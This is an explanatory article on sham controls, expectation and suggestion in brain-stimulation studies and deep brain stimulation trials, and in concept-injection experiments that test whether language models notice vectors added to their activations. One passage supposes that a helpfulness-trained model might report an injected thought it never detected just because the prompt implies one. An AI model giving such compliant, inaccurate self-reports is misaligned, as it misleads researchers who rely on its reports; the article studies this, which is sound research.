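# Sham trials, suggestion and expectation effects in brain stimulation and concept injection experiments

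## Why reports of an intervention need a control

Some experiments directly change the inner workings of a system and then ask the system whether it noticed. In neurosurgery, experimenters pass a weak electric current through a small patch of an awake patient's brain. In research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, they add a pattern of numbers to the model's internal state while it reads or writes. In both kinds of experiment, a subject can answer "yes" when nothing has happened, which is an old problem in psychology. To measure how often this occurs, experimenters run some trials that leave out the intervention but are otherwise the same.

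### A mapping session

Most patients who undergo intracranial stimulation (a brief, weak current between electrodes in or on the brain) have epilepsy that medication does not control. To find where the seizures start, surgeons implant tens to hundreds of electrode contacts, in grids on the brain's surface or along thin probes that reach deeper. Clinicians then use the same contacts to map what the surrounding tissue does, so that surgeons can spare areas needed for speech and movement.

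*Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2020) describes a typical stimulation session. The clinician chooses two neighbouring electrode contacts, passes an alternating current of 2 to 10 milliamperes between them for one or two seconds, then asks an open question such as "Did you notice anything?" or "Any change?" If the patient noticed nothing, the clinician usually gives a stronger pulse within seconds. If the patient describes something complicated, follow-up questions may take a minute or two. The clinician works through the contacts one after another, and a session typically lasts 45 to 90 minutes.

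Stimulation often has no perceptible effect, so "no" is often the correct answer when a patient is asked whether they felt something. *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (Raccah, Block and Fox) summarises a survey of 1,537 electrode sites in 67 patients. Stimulation had a perceptible effect about 67% of the time in regions such as the primary visual cortex, and least often at the very front of the brain. The effect may be a flash of light, a pain, a distorted face or a strong will to persevere. The clinician also cannot work out from the electrode's position what the patient should have felt. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites on the inner faces of the two hemispheres and found sites that produced bodily sensations only millimetres from sites that produced nothing.

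### An injection trial

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. The residual stream is the running total of these numbers, which each layer reads from and adds to.

A concept vector is a pattern of activations that represents a word or idea. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers made a vector for "all caps" by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt written in capital letters. For a more systematic test, they asked the model to "tell me about" each of 50 random words, recorded its activations on the last token before its reply, and subtracted the average over other words to isolate what set each word apart.

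The researchers begin the trial by telling the model that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations. They then add the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a layer about two thirds of the way through worked best. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues throughout the model's answer. The researchers ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and if the model answers yes, it has to say what the thought is about. A second model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise the tested model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

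### What rests on the answer

In both brain stimulation and concept injection, experimenters know what they did to the subject, but they have to ask whether the subject noticed, because outward effects rarely settle the question. A sense of foreboding caused by stimulation isn't visible the way a hand twitch is when current reaches the motor cortex. Injecting a vector for "bread" can make a model write about bread, which shows that the vector influenced the output but not whether the model registered anything unusual.

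Fox and Parvizi describe brain stimulation aimed at mood and other subjective states as "deeply dependent on first-person reports". Such reports vary for reasons that have little to do with the current, including what Lyu and colleagues list as the patient's attention, verbal capacity and willingness to describe inner states. Willingness has a rough counterpart in language models. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

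The answers also matter to people who ask which systems have experiences and what in those systems produces them. For instance, Raccah and colleagues argue against theories that place consciousness in the prefrontal cortex, partly because patients so rarely notice stimulation there. That part of the argument depends on how reliable the patients' reports are.

### How a "yes" can arise without detection

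The simplest way to report an intervention without detecting it is to guess. A patient who has heard the same question forty times and is unsure about this one may just pick an answer. Language models are also prone to plausible guesses because their training text is full of people describing their thoughts. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, this gives them "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

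Compliance can also produce false reports. Patients may want to help the doctor who is about to operate on them, and they can easily tell that the doctor would find a "yes" more useful than another "no". A model trained to be helpful could plausibly report an injected thought for a similar reason when the prompt says that thoughts are being injected.

A patient can also report a real feeling and be wrong about its cause, since minds and bodies fluctuate all the time. One of Fox and Parvizi's patients reported an urge to urinate after a trial without current, which the researchers think may well have been an ordinary urge that happened to come at that moment. They suspect similar confusion in an earlier study of stimulation through the scalp, where people given only sham stimulation reported fatigue, pain, anxiety and changes of mood. These false reports are awkward because they closely resemble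 the symptoms that doctors hope to treat with stimulation.

Finally, words and circumstances may produce much or all of the experience itself. In 1934 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the right temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, who cried out that a crowd of people was shouting at her. Penfield wrote that, "on inquiry", she said she could hear her mother and brothers. He came to regard such reports as replayed memories. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, defends a different account, in which something comes to mind, the patient takes it for a memory, and the patient then reports a memory. The current could have brought something to the girl's mind, because the stimulated site is next to the auditory cortex. A surgeon's expectations and questions might influence whether a patient takes the experience for a memory, though they can also bring something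 to mind in the first place. Sjöberg does not claim to have proved any of this, and nobody seems to have recorded how the girl and Penfield concluded that what she heard was a memory.

Sjöberg also discusses a suggestion by Curot and colleagues that surgeons who find these experiences interesting ask about them more, which encourages patients to describe them. Such questioning may well bring out faint effects that patients would otherwise not have mentioned, but it may also bring out false reports, and no one can tell the two apart from the answers alone.

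### Expectation, suggestion and demand characteristics

Three terms for these influences are easy to confuse. *Expectation* is the subject's belief that an intervention or an effect will occur or, for a model, information in its prompt that one will occur. It can arise without anyone saying anything. For example, a patient who has answered "nothing" to two pulses, and has learned that a stronger one tends to follow, expects to feel the third.

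*Suggestion* is the use of words or cues that invite a particular experience or report. Unlike "Did you notice anything?", the question "Do you feel a tingling in your hand?" is a suggestion, because it gives the patient a specific sensation to look for and perhaps find.

*Demand characteristics* are cues from which subjects can infer which answer the experimenter wants. For example, a doctor might lean forward and take notes whenever the patient reports something, and otherwise move on in silence. The patient can see that the doctor wants reports, even without knowing whether the next pulse is real or being told what it might feel like.

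The difference matters because demand characteristics can change an answer without changing the experience, whereas suggestion can change the experience too. A single sentence often combines expectation, suggestion and demand. A doctor who says "We are about to stimulate your memory area, and I'd love to hear what comes back to you" has created an expectation, suggested a memory and shown that they hope to hear one. Separating a changed experience from a changed answer is even harder with a language model, because nobody knows whether it has experiences, but researchers can measure whether the wording of the prompt alters its reports. Some of the detail in those reports probably comes from the prompt. When Claude Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense", the researchers treated the description as a possible embellishment and counted only the detection and naming of the concept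 as verified.

### Separating detection from readiness to say yes

The basic measure in such an experiment is the *hit rate*, H, the share of real interventions that the subject reports. A patient who says yes on every trial has a hit rate of 100%, so H means little without the *false-positive rate*, F, the share of trials without an intervention on which the subject reports one.

To measure F, clinicians use sham stimulation, a trial run like a real one except that no current flows. The equivalent for a language model is a no-injection trial, with the same prompt and question. Not every study has such trials. *Somatosensation Evoked by Cortical Surface Stimulation of the Human Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports stimulating two participants with a current that generally rose step by step, starting as low as 0.5 milliamperes. The study had no trials at zero current, which would have been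 difficult within a clinical evaluation, and the paper acknowledges that this might have biased the sensory threshold. If each pulse is stronger than the last, a patient's expectation can rise with the current.

Psychologists use a statistical method called signal detection theory to combine the two rates. In its model, every trial gives the subject some amount of evidence that something happened. This amount follows a bell curve on trials without an intervention, and a second bell curve with the same width but a higher mean on trials with one. The subject says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a certain threshold.

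*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The further apart they lie, the better the subject can tell an intervention from nothing. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c belongs to a cautious subject who needs a lot of evidence, a negative c to one who says yes readily. Both follow from the two rates:

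d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the line. If the no-intervention curve peaks at zero and the line is at k, the false-positive rate is the share of that curve above k, so z(F) = −k. The other curve peaks at d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, and the line's position relative to it, k − d′/2, equals the expression for c.

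A hypothetical patient reports 80% of real pulses and 5% of sham ones. The doctor then says that stimulation is likely on each trial, and the session continues.

| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 80% | 5% | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| After the remark | 95% | 20% | 1.64 | −0.84 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The remark makes the patient readier to say yes, but the patient still tells current from no current exactly as well as before. Over 100 real and 100 sham trials, the number of yes answers rises from 85 to 115, and the number of false yes answers rises from 5 to 20. Without the sham trials, the doctor would see only the hit rate rise from 80% to 95% and might conclude that the remark had sharpened the patient's perception.

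Compliance, freer guessing or a tingle brought on by the doctor's remark could each produce the same shift in c, so the shift doesn't show why the patient became readier to report a sensation. d′ measures only how well the patient can tell whether something happened. A patient could detect every pulse and still give a description shaped partly by the questions, as the girl in Penfield's operating room did.

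It is also hard to estimate a patient's false-positive rate from one short session. With four sham trials, a single mistaken yes gives a rate of 25%, and no mistakes gives 0%, for which z is infinite and d′ cannot be computed without a correction. Pooling patients helps, and Fox and Parvizi counted 11 false reports in 159 sham trials across 44 people, but a pooled rate can hide one suggestible patient among many cautious ones. No-injection trials are much easier to run, but even zero false positives in a hundred trials, as with the production Claude models, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

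## Sham stimulation in awake patients

Surgeons have been stimulating the brains of awake patients for nearly 150 years, and clinicians now routinely include sham trials when they do so. Yet Fox and Parvizi knew of very little research on how often patients report something when no current flows. This makes it hard to tell how many patients in older case reports, including Penfield's, would have given the same answer without any current.

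### How a sham trial runs

In the Stanford sessions that Fox and Parvizi analysed, the clinician runs a sham trial by adjusting the stimulator's settings, pressing the same buttons as for a real pulse and asking the usual open question, but no current flows. The patient doesn't know the order of the trials, though the clinician does.

Trials typically come 10 to 20 seconds apart, so a patient may have gone through dozens of rounds of button presses and questions before a sham trial. The sham reproduces everything in the round that might prompt the patient to say yes, except the current.

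Clinicians give sham trials unevenly over a session. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) write that they gave sham trials occasionally, "particularly when unusual or intense effects were reported". This makes clinical sense, because doctors most want to check strange reports. But a patient who has just felt something intense may be more likely than usual to report something else, and some of the original sensation may remain. False reports are therefore probably more common on these trials than they would be if sham trials were spread evenly.

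The group also used sham trials to check individual sites. If a patient reported something during a sham trial at a site, the researchers did not count the real effect there as valid. They could check only a minority of sites this way. They gave 116 sham trials, each involving a pair of contacts, so the shams covered at most 232 of the study's 1,537 electrode contacts.

### False reports in 44 patients

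Fox and Parvizi counted 159 sham trials in more than a decade of mapping sessions. Patients gave false reports in 11 of them, a false-positive rate of 6.9%. Thirty-three of the 44 patients gave none, and the other 11 gave one each. No patient produced an elaborate story or the kind of movement that might suggest a psychological cause.

The 95% confidence interval for the rate, by Wilson's method, is 3.9% to 12.0%. This calculation treats the trials as independent, which isn't quite right when several come from the same patient. At a rate of 6.9%, a session with 40 pulses that the patient could not feel would produce about three false reports. It would produce one or two at the lower limit of the interval and about five at the upper limit.

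The absence of elaborate reports matters more than the 6.9% for understanding the stranger effects of stimulation, such as a sense of foreboding or a voice from the past. There were no such reports in 159 trials, so the true rate on sham trials is probably below about 2%. Patients seem very unlikely to invent a whole scene, at least when asked an open question. The result doesn't refute Sjöberg's account of elicited memories, though, because a sham trial may give the patient nothing to mistake for a memory.

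The study is also much less informative about individuals than about the group. Patients had an average of 3.6 sham trials, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so some had only one or two. A patient who gives a false report on one sham in five still has a 41% chance of making no mistakes over four trials, compared with 6% for someone who says yes half the time. Probably few of the 33 error-free patients were saying yes almost indiscriminately, but some could have been considerably more suggestible than the pooled rate implies.

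No patient made two mistakes, which is only mild evidence against a small group of very suggestible patients. If the 11 mistakes had fallen at random among the 159 trials, about two pairs of them, on average, would have landed on the same patient, but chance could easily have produced none.

Fox and Parvizi also considered whether cognitive impairment, which is common in severe epilepsy, might explain some of the mistakes. They had IQ scores for 32 patients and found no significant correlation with false-positive rates (r = 0.18, p = 0.33). If anything, patients with higher scores made more false reports. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.18 to 0.50, so a strong tendency for patients with lower scores to make more false reports seems unlikely. However, each patient's false-positive rate came from a handful of trials, and the resulting noise could hide a moderate relationship.

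The same group had published a different count a few months earlier. Fox and colleagues found 11 false reports in 116 sham trials (9.5%) in 67 patients. Seven patients gave all 11, and one of them gave five, which shows how a pooled rate can hide a suggestible patient. In Fox and Parvizi's count, no patient gave more than one. Both samples came from the same hospital and overlapping years, so they probably share patients, but Fox and Parvizi don't explain why their count includes no one with five false reports. They may have selected their sample differently or rescored some answers.

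### Were the false reports after-effects?

Fox and Parvizi suspect that even 6.9% is too high, because many of the false reports resembled the effects of earlier pulses. Two patients smelled something when they received real current in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and reported similar smells on a sham trial moments later. Another patient gave a false report straight after a real pulse had set off a mild seizure with an aura, the unusual sensations that can come with a seizure's onset. The researchers would also accept excluding the report of an urge to urinate. Without these four reports, the rate would fall to 7 in 159, or 4.4%.

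Sensations sometimes outlast the current. One patient in the 2020 study said of a tingling in the fingers, "I can still feel it." If a smell takes half a minute to fade, the patient may well still notice it when asked the next question. The patient would then be reporting a real experience and be wrong only about whether the latest trial caused it.

But expectation would produce much the same reports as a lingering sensation. A patient who has just smelled something and then hears the same question again knows what to search for. If the patient then reports a faint smell like the previous one, it could be either a lingering sensation or an expected one. The seizure case is more convincing because the seizure is a likely cause of the patient's sensations.

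Another objection to discarding these reports afterwards is that researchers have much more reason to look for innocent explanations of a yes on a sham trial, which they know is a mistake, than of a yes to a real pulse. But a smell can also linger into a real trial at a site that does nothing, and an ordinary urge to urinate can coincide with real current. The researchers might then credit the current with an effect it did not have.

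Sham trials estimate how many of the yes answers on real trials would have occurred anyway, whatever the reason. The false-positive rate should therefore include after-effects and coincidences, unless researchers remove them from the real trials by the same rules. Fox and Parvizi kept all 11 reports in their main figure, so 6.9% is a better false-positive rate to use than 4.4%.

Clinicians could test Fox and Parvizi's explanation by varying the wait before a sham trial. A lingering smell should fade over a minute or two, whereas the patient's expectation of another smell might well last longer. If the false reports disappeared after longer waits, that would favour their explanation. Clinicians could also wait to start each trial until the patient confirmed that the last sensation had gone.

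### The 2026 count

A preprint from August 2026 appears to report a far lower rate. Lyu and colleagues stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus of 63 patients, and excluded effects that patients also reported during sham trials. They describe such reports as "very rare (3 of 1837 trials)". They don't make clear whether 1,837 counts only sham trials or all trials, even in the caption of Figure 1d, which compares real and sham trials.

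If all 1,837 were sham trials, the false-positive rate is 0.16%, about 42 times lower than Fox and Parvizi's. Patients would also have had an average of 29 sham trials each, eight times as many as in the earlier study. Lyu and colleagues call their result consistent with that study, which would be odd given such a large difference.

If 1,837 is the total number of trials, each site had an average of 2.8, and the number of sham trials is unknown. Three false reports in 43 sham trials would give a rate of 7%, and three in 300 would give 1%. The researchers write that they "always applied" repeated and sham trials to classify a site, which suggests several hundred shams, but also that they interleaved shams "when clinically feasible", which suggests fewer. Until they clarify the count, 0.16% is not a reliable false-positive rate.

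| Study | Sham trials | False reports | Rate (95% interval) | Patients with a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 116 | 11 | 9.5% (5.4–16.2%) | 7, one of them with five |
| Fox and Parvizi | 159 | 11 | 6.9% (3.9–12.0%) | 11, with one each |
| Lyu and colleagues, if 1,837 counts only sham trials | 1,837 | 3 | 0.16% (0.06–0.5%) | Unclear |
| Lyu and colleagues, if 1,837 counts all trials | Unknown | 3 | Unknown | Unclear |

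All three studies come from Stanford teams with Josef Parvizi as a senior member, so they are not independent replications. In these studies, experienced clinicians asked patients open questions. The rate of responses to sham stimulation could be very different at a hospital where doctors ask leading questions such as "Do you feel a tingling?"

### Silent sites as a second control

Real pulses also help check whether patients say yes too readily, because many pulses have no noticeable effect. Researchers call a site silent if the patient reports nothing and shows no visible response even after repeated pulses at higher currents. In an essay on the 2020 study, *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, Fox notes that early investigators had already found such regions in the prefrontal cortex, citing lectures Ferrier published in 1890.

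At a silent site, unlike in a sham trial, the clinician delivers real current and doesn't know beforehand that the patient will feel nothing, so the clinician's manner cannot give that away. Fox and colleagues found that 964 of their 1,537 contacts were silent, which suggests that the button presses and the question are not enough on their own to make most patients report something.

The measurements are evidence against weak current as the reason some contacts were silent. The strongest pulse at silent contacts averaged 6.54 milliamperes, while the weakest pulse that produced an effect at responsive contacts averaged 4.68. Silent contacts had the higher average in all seven brain networks that the researchers examined. Lyu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between responsive and silent sites in current (p = 0.6) or duration, though the difference in duration came close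 (p = 0.06).

The clearest example comes from *Direct cortical stimulation of human posteromedial cortex* (Foster and Parvizi, 2017), which analysed 885 stimulations in 25 patients with electrodes across this region. The posteromedial cortex lies towards the back of the brain's inner surface and becomes active when people recall events from their own lives. Stimulation reliably produced movements or bodily sensations just above the region and visual effects just below it. Within the region, it produced no reported or observable effects. In every patient, some of the sites where stimulation had no effect had shown clear electrical activity during autobiographical recall, so dead tissue or a faulty electrode doesn't explain the result.

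This region is a better control than a collection of silent sites from around the brain. Researchers label a site silent because the patient reported nothing there, so silent sites can't have false reports. If a patient repeatedly imagined a tingle at a site, researchers would class it as responsive. Foster and Parvizi avoided some of this circularity by using anatomy to draw the region's boundaries, which let them count any yes answers inside it.

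In an earlier conference abstract on 15 patients, *Functional mapping of the posteromedial cortex in conscious human subjects*, Foster and Parvizi (2012) reported that 13.7% of stimulations within the region produced an effect, rather than none. They attributed these effects to current spreading into neighbouring areas, because all of them closely resembled the movements and sensations typical of those areas. Like the explanation about lingering smells, this one came after the fact, but the anatomy supports it. Expectation alone would not obviously lead patients to report sensations typical of neighbouring areas, unless they had just felt them.

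The later figure of zero is surprisingly low if patients give false reports on 6.9% of all trials. Even if only 100 of the 885 stimulations fell inside the region, there should have been about seven false reports at that rate. One possible reason is that clinicians tend to give sham trials after intense effects, when false reports may be more likely. In that case, 6.9% would overstate the error rate in an ordinary stretch of a session. Researchers may also have set aside isolated reports that they couldn't reproduce, which would make the zero partly a product of the screening.

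Sites that receive several pulses also need a stricter standard than those that receive one. If each pulse has a 6.9% chance of producing a false report, the chance of at least one false report in five pulses is about 30%. Fox and colleagues classed 37% of all contacts as responsive, and only 21% in the default network, a set of regions that includes the posteromedial cortex. A single yes from several pulses would therefore be poor evidence that a contact had an effect. They required effects to recur on repetition whenever they had time to check, which removes much of this problem.

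Some patients may also report nothing because they missed an effect. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that stimulating regions involved in thought and memory might produce a vague effect, or one that the patient mistakes for an ordinary passing thought. They doubt that this happens often, because patients can be persistent and eloquent when they describe odd experiences, and are unlikely to daydream in a busy hospital room while being asked a question every few seconds. They also cite the low false-positive rate as a sign that patients can tell their own background thoughts from the effects of current.

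A low false-positive rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because a cautious patient makes few false reports but also misses many faint effects. Only the hit rate could show whether a patient is missing them, and researchers cannot calculate it properly when it is unclear which pulses the patient should have felt. Without a hit rate, they also cannot calculate d′ from the sham counts.

Stimulation might also change what a patient can do without changing what the patient notices at rest. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* suggests that Foster and Parvizi may have found nothing because their patients had no suitable task. In the small study that paper reports, stimulating sites in the same network affected how patients performed on a test of creative thinking. Foster and Parvizi also call for stimulation during cognitive tests. If the current at silent sites does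 have such effects, those sites can still be used to measure how readily patients say they noticed something, but patients noticing nothing would not show that the current did nothing.

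## Blinding patients, clinicians and raters

In a sham trial, the stimulator delivers no current. Blinding keeps people from knowing which trials are shams, and a session can include sham trials without being blinded. For example, if a stimulator clicked only when it delivered current, patients could learn to say they felt nothing whenever they didn't hear a click.

Researchers usually call a study single-blind if the patients don't know which trials are real but the people dealing with them do, and double-blind if neither group knows. These labels are rather coarse, because different people may set the current, ask the question, write down the reply, and decide whether "maybe a sort of flutter" counts as an effect.

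Expectation can shift a patient's criterion without changing d′, but broken blinding can inflate d′. Suppose a clinician knows which trials are real and sounds eager when asking about a real pulse but uninterested when asking about a sham. A patient who feels nothing might say yes to 60% of the eager questions and 10% of the uninterested ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 based entirely on the clinician's cues. The false-positive rate would not reveal the problem, because this kind of leak keeps it low.

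Raters can introduce the same error without meeting the patient. If they know the trial type, they may count a vague reply as an effect after a real pulse but dismiss it as chatter after a sham.

### Blinding a bedside session

In a March 2026 preprint, *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues describe unusually careful precautions. They stimulated 342 pairs of contacts in the insulae of 50 patients. The insula is a region of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere that is involved in pain and other bodily feelings.

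The patient sits upright in bed, facing a camera, with no investigator in direct view whose expression or posture could reveal whether a trial is real. Staff silently set the location, the current and whether the trial is real or sham. The stimulator's built-in sham function delivers 0 milliamperes. Sham trials come at random points throughout the session, which avoids the bias of giving them mainly after intense effects.

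During each trial, a neurologist watches the computer while a second observer writes down the settings and a few keywords from the patient's description. An outside rater who knows neither the study's aims nor the settings later transcribes the recordings word for word. The researchers compare the transcripts with the bedside notes and check the recordings to settle any differences.

This protocol blinds the patient and the transcriber, but apparently not the others in the room. The observer knows the settings because they write them down, and Parvizi and colleagues don't describe the neurologist as blind. The patient can't see the observer or the neurologist but can presumably hear them, so a change in tone or an extra follow-up question could still give the patient clues. Blinding the transcriber doesn't remove the effect of a leading question, but a verbatim transcript lets other people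 find it.

Someone has to know the stimulation settings, because stimulation can set off seizures. But a colleague who can't see the screen could ask the questions, or the team could play a recording of the same question on every trial.

Parvizi and colleagues accepted a report only if it occurred with real current and not with sham, recurred when they stimulated the site again, and grew stronger with more current. A blinded patient would find it hard to meet the last condition by guessing. However, the team raised the current systematically, so a patient whose descriptions became more vivid over repeated tests of a site could appear to respond to the current. Shuffling the order of the currents would separate the effect of current from the effect of repeated testing.

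The insula mostly deals with the opposite side of the body. When patients named a side, it was opposite the stimulated hemisphere in 99.2% of cases, which is the best evidence that they were reporting real effects, because blind guessing would be correct about half the time. However, 29 of the 50 patients had insular contacts on only one side and could have kept naming the same side after one real sensation, so the 21 patients with contacts on both sides provide a fairer test.

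### Blinding a treatment that lasts for months

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin near the collarbone, which can deliver current for years. Researchers can compare patients whose generators deliver current with patients whose generators do not. The blinding then has to last through months of ordinary life, rather than only until the patient answers, as it does at the bedside.

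This kind of sham tests the effect of the current but not of the operation, because every patient has had brain surgery and hopes it will help. Inserting the electrodes also causes a small injury that may change symptoms for a while. To test the operation as well, researchers would need sham surgery, in which surgeons imitate the procedure but leave out the treatment.

Two American trials tested deep brain stimulation this way in people whose depression had resisted other treatments. The larger one, BROADEN, targeted white matter in the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017) reports that researchers implanted stimulators in 90 patients and about two weeks later randomly assigned 60 to active stimulation and 30 to sham for six months. One programmer at each site knew who was in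 which group, but the patients and the rest of the team, including those who rated the depression, did not.

The programmer held a sham programming session for each patient in the control group, and both groups then had similar visits. If an active patient's depression score had fallen by less than 10% since the previous rating, the programmer raised the current from 4 to 6 milliamperes, and later to 8. The researchers counted a patient as a responder if the depression score, averaged over months four to six, had fallen by at least 40% and general functioning had not worsened. Twelve of the 60 active patients (20%) and five of the 30 sham patients (17%) responded.

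The smaller trial, RECLAIM, targeted the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in motivation and reward. Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*, assigned 30 patients to active or sham stimulation for 16 weeks. The required 50% fall in depression score was achieved by 3 of 15 active patients and 2 of 14 sham patients. According to a later review, *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum*, the average score fell 8 points in the active group, from 37.7 to 29.7, and 9 points in the sham group, from 36.4 to 27.4.

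Earlier studies of the same two targets had much better results, but they were open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew the stimulation was on. The RECLAIM comparison in the table comes from the largest published open-label study that *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* cites for that target.

| Trial | Blinded phase | Response, active | Response, sham | Earlier open-label response |
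|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROADEN | 6 months | 12 of 60 (20%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | About 50% at 6 months |
| RECLAIM | 16 weeks | 3 of 15 (20%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 8 of 15 (53%) at 3 months |

The BROADEN results don't fit very well with the idea that a large placebo response hid the benefit of the current. When its researchers planned the trial, they expected up to 18.5% of sham patients and at least 40% of active patients to respond. The sham group responded at about the rate they expected, but the active group's rate was half what they expected.

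Patients' uncertainty about whether they were being treated could explain some of that shortfall. Patients in the open-label studies knew that the device was on, while a BROADEN patient had a one-in-three chance of receiving no stimulation. The doctors in open-label studies may also have rated patients more generously. But BROADEN's patients had been depressed for longer on average than those in earlier studies, and its rules for adjusting the current were rigid, so uncertainty can't explain the whole shortfall.

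After the 16 weeks in RECLAIM, every patient knew that the stimulation was on, yet the response rates at 12, 18 and 24 months were only 20%, 26.7% and 23.3%. If certainty alone had produced the earlier 53% response rate, restoring that certainty should have led to higher rates than these. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because patients who had already gone four months without improving had good reason to expect little benefit.

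The sham patients' improvement reflects more than expectation. Depression fluctuates, and people tend to enter trials when they feel especially bad, so some are likely to improve anyway. BROADEN reduced this problem by excluding anyone who improved by more than 20% between two baseline visits. It could do less about the effect of attention from staff, who contacted patients every week or two. That contact might well help a severely depressed person regardless of stimulation.

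Neither trial rules out a benefit. BROADEN's difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 13 points in favour of sham to 20 in favour of real stimulation, and RECLAIM's interval is wider still. Any benefit may also take longer to appear than the blinded phases lasted. The meta-analysis *Efficacy of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* estimates that patients take around 23 months to reach a 50% improvement. But it found larger effects in open-label trials than in randomised ones, and could not adequately distinguish the time course of improvement under real stimulation from that under sham.

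A two-year sham phase would give stronger evidence, but few doctors would want to leave severely depressed patients without treatment for that long. Even in BROADEN's six-month blinded phase, patients whose scores worsened by 25% or more counted as treatment failures and left the phase.

### How patients find out

Patients can learn which group they are in from side effects. The journal commentary *A negative randomised sham-controlled trial of ventral capsule/ventral striatum stimulation* points out that in RECLAIM, only the active group had episodes of abnormally raised mood or loss of restraint. Two patients had hypomania, one had mania and two had disinhibition. Hypomania was a known risk at this target, so a patient who suddenly needed little sleep and felt wonderful might have guessed that they were receiving active stimulation. The psychiatrist rating that patient might have guessed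 it too.

Patients who work out that they are receiving current should become more hopeful, and raters who work it out may score those patients more favorably. Both effects would make the treatment look better than it is, so the possible unblinding in RECLAIM is a poor explanation for the trial's negative result. It would have been a much bigger problem if the trial had found a benefit.

Patients can also recognise real stimulation from memory. Doctors usually tune a stimulator by trying different contacts and asking what the patient feels, which teaches the patient what real current feels like. BROADEN avoided this by delivering no current during surgery or before random assignment. As a result, nobody could tune the device to the patient's reactions before the blinded phase began.

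*Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule* (Plow, Malone and Machado, 2013) describes the protocol for a trial with ten patients who have thalamic pain syndrome, a severe and persistent pain that can follow a stroke. The team waits at least a month after surgery for the effects of the surgical injury to fade, then adjusts the stimulation while patients describe changes in mood, anxiety and pain. After finding the best settings, the team turns the stimulation off for about a month so that patients' memory of how it felt can weaken.

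The patients then receive either those settings or 0 volts for three months and switch to the other for three more. The generator stays on throughout, because a medical test that happened to show it was off would reveal the sham even if patients felt no difference. It is unclear whether a month is long enough for patients to forget relief from pain that nothing else has helped.

This swap makes the trial a crossover, in which every patient receives both treatments. Because patients serve as their own controls, a crossover can use far fewer of them, which helps when each one needs brain surgery. Raymaekers, Luyten and colleagues (2017), in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder*, first ran a short crossover, with a week of stimulation and a week without in random order, and then a second one with two-month periods.

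Crossovers are harder to blind than trials with separate groups because each patient can compare the two conditions. Effects may also carry over from the first period into the second, and this is more likely when the periods are short. A patient might still feel well during a sham week because of the current in the week before, which would make the treatment look weaker than it is.

Plow and colleagues acknowledge that a large benefit can also break the blinding. If the pain vanishes in one period and returns in the other, most patients will guess correctly which period was the real treatment, however carefully the team has hidden the settings. No change to the sham would prevent this, because patients are guessing from the effect the trial measures.

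An equipment failure is occasionally harder to notice than a planned sham. The RECLAIM commentary notes that most patients who respond to active stimulation seem to relapse when doctors stop it or when the battery runs down. A relapse that begins before anyone notices the flat battery is better evidence that the stimulation was helping, because a patient who knows the device is off may relapse partly out of disappointment. The commentary doesn't separate these two situations.

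### Asking patients to guess

Researchers commonly test blinding by asking participants which treatment they think they had, but the answers are hard to interpret. Plow and colleagues planned to give separate questionnaires to patients and to the investigators who assess them.

The share of correct guesses can be misleading. For example, in *Generalized learning induced by training and tDCS*, Ehrhardt, Wards and colleagues (2025) gave 178 people four sessions of training with real or sham stimulation through the scalp. After a final set of tests, they asked participants which kind they had received, and 119 (67%) guessed correctly, which looks well above chance. The paper's totals imply the following split.

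| | Guessed "active" | Guessed "sham" |
|---|---|---|
| Real current (142 people) | 114 | 28 |
| Sham (36 people) | 31 | 5 |

Almost everyone guessed "active", including 31 of the 36 people in the sham group. Most guesses were correct because four fifths of the participants had received current. Someone with no information who always answered "active" would have been right 80% of the time, more often than the participants were.

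In signal detection theory, if "active" counts as a yes, the hit rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 86%, so d′ is about −0.2 and the criterion is about −1.0. The participants couldn't tell real current from sham, but they were strongly inclined to believe they had received real current.

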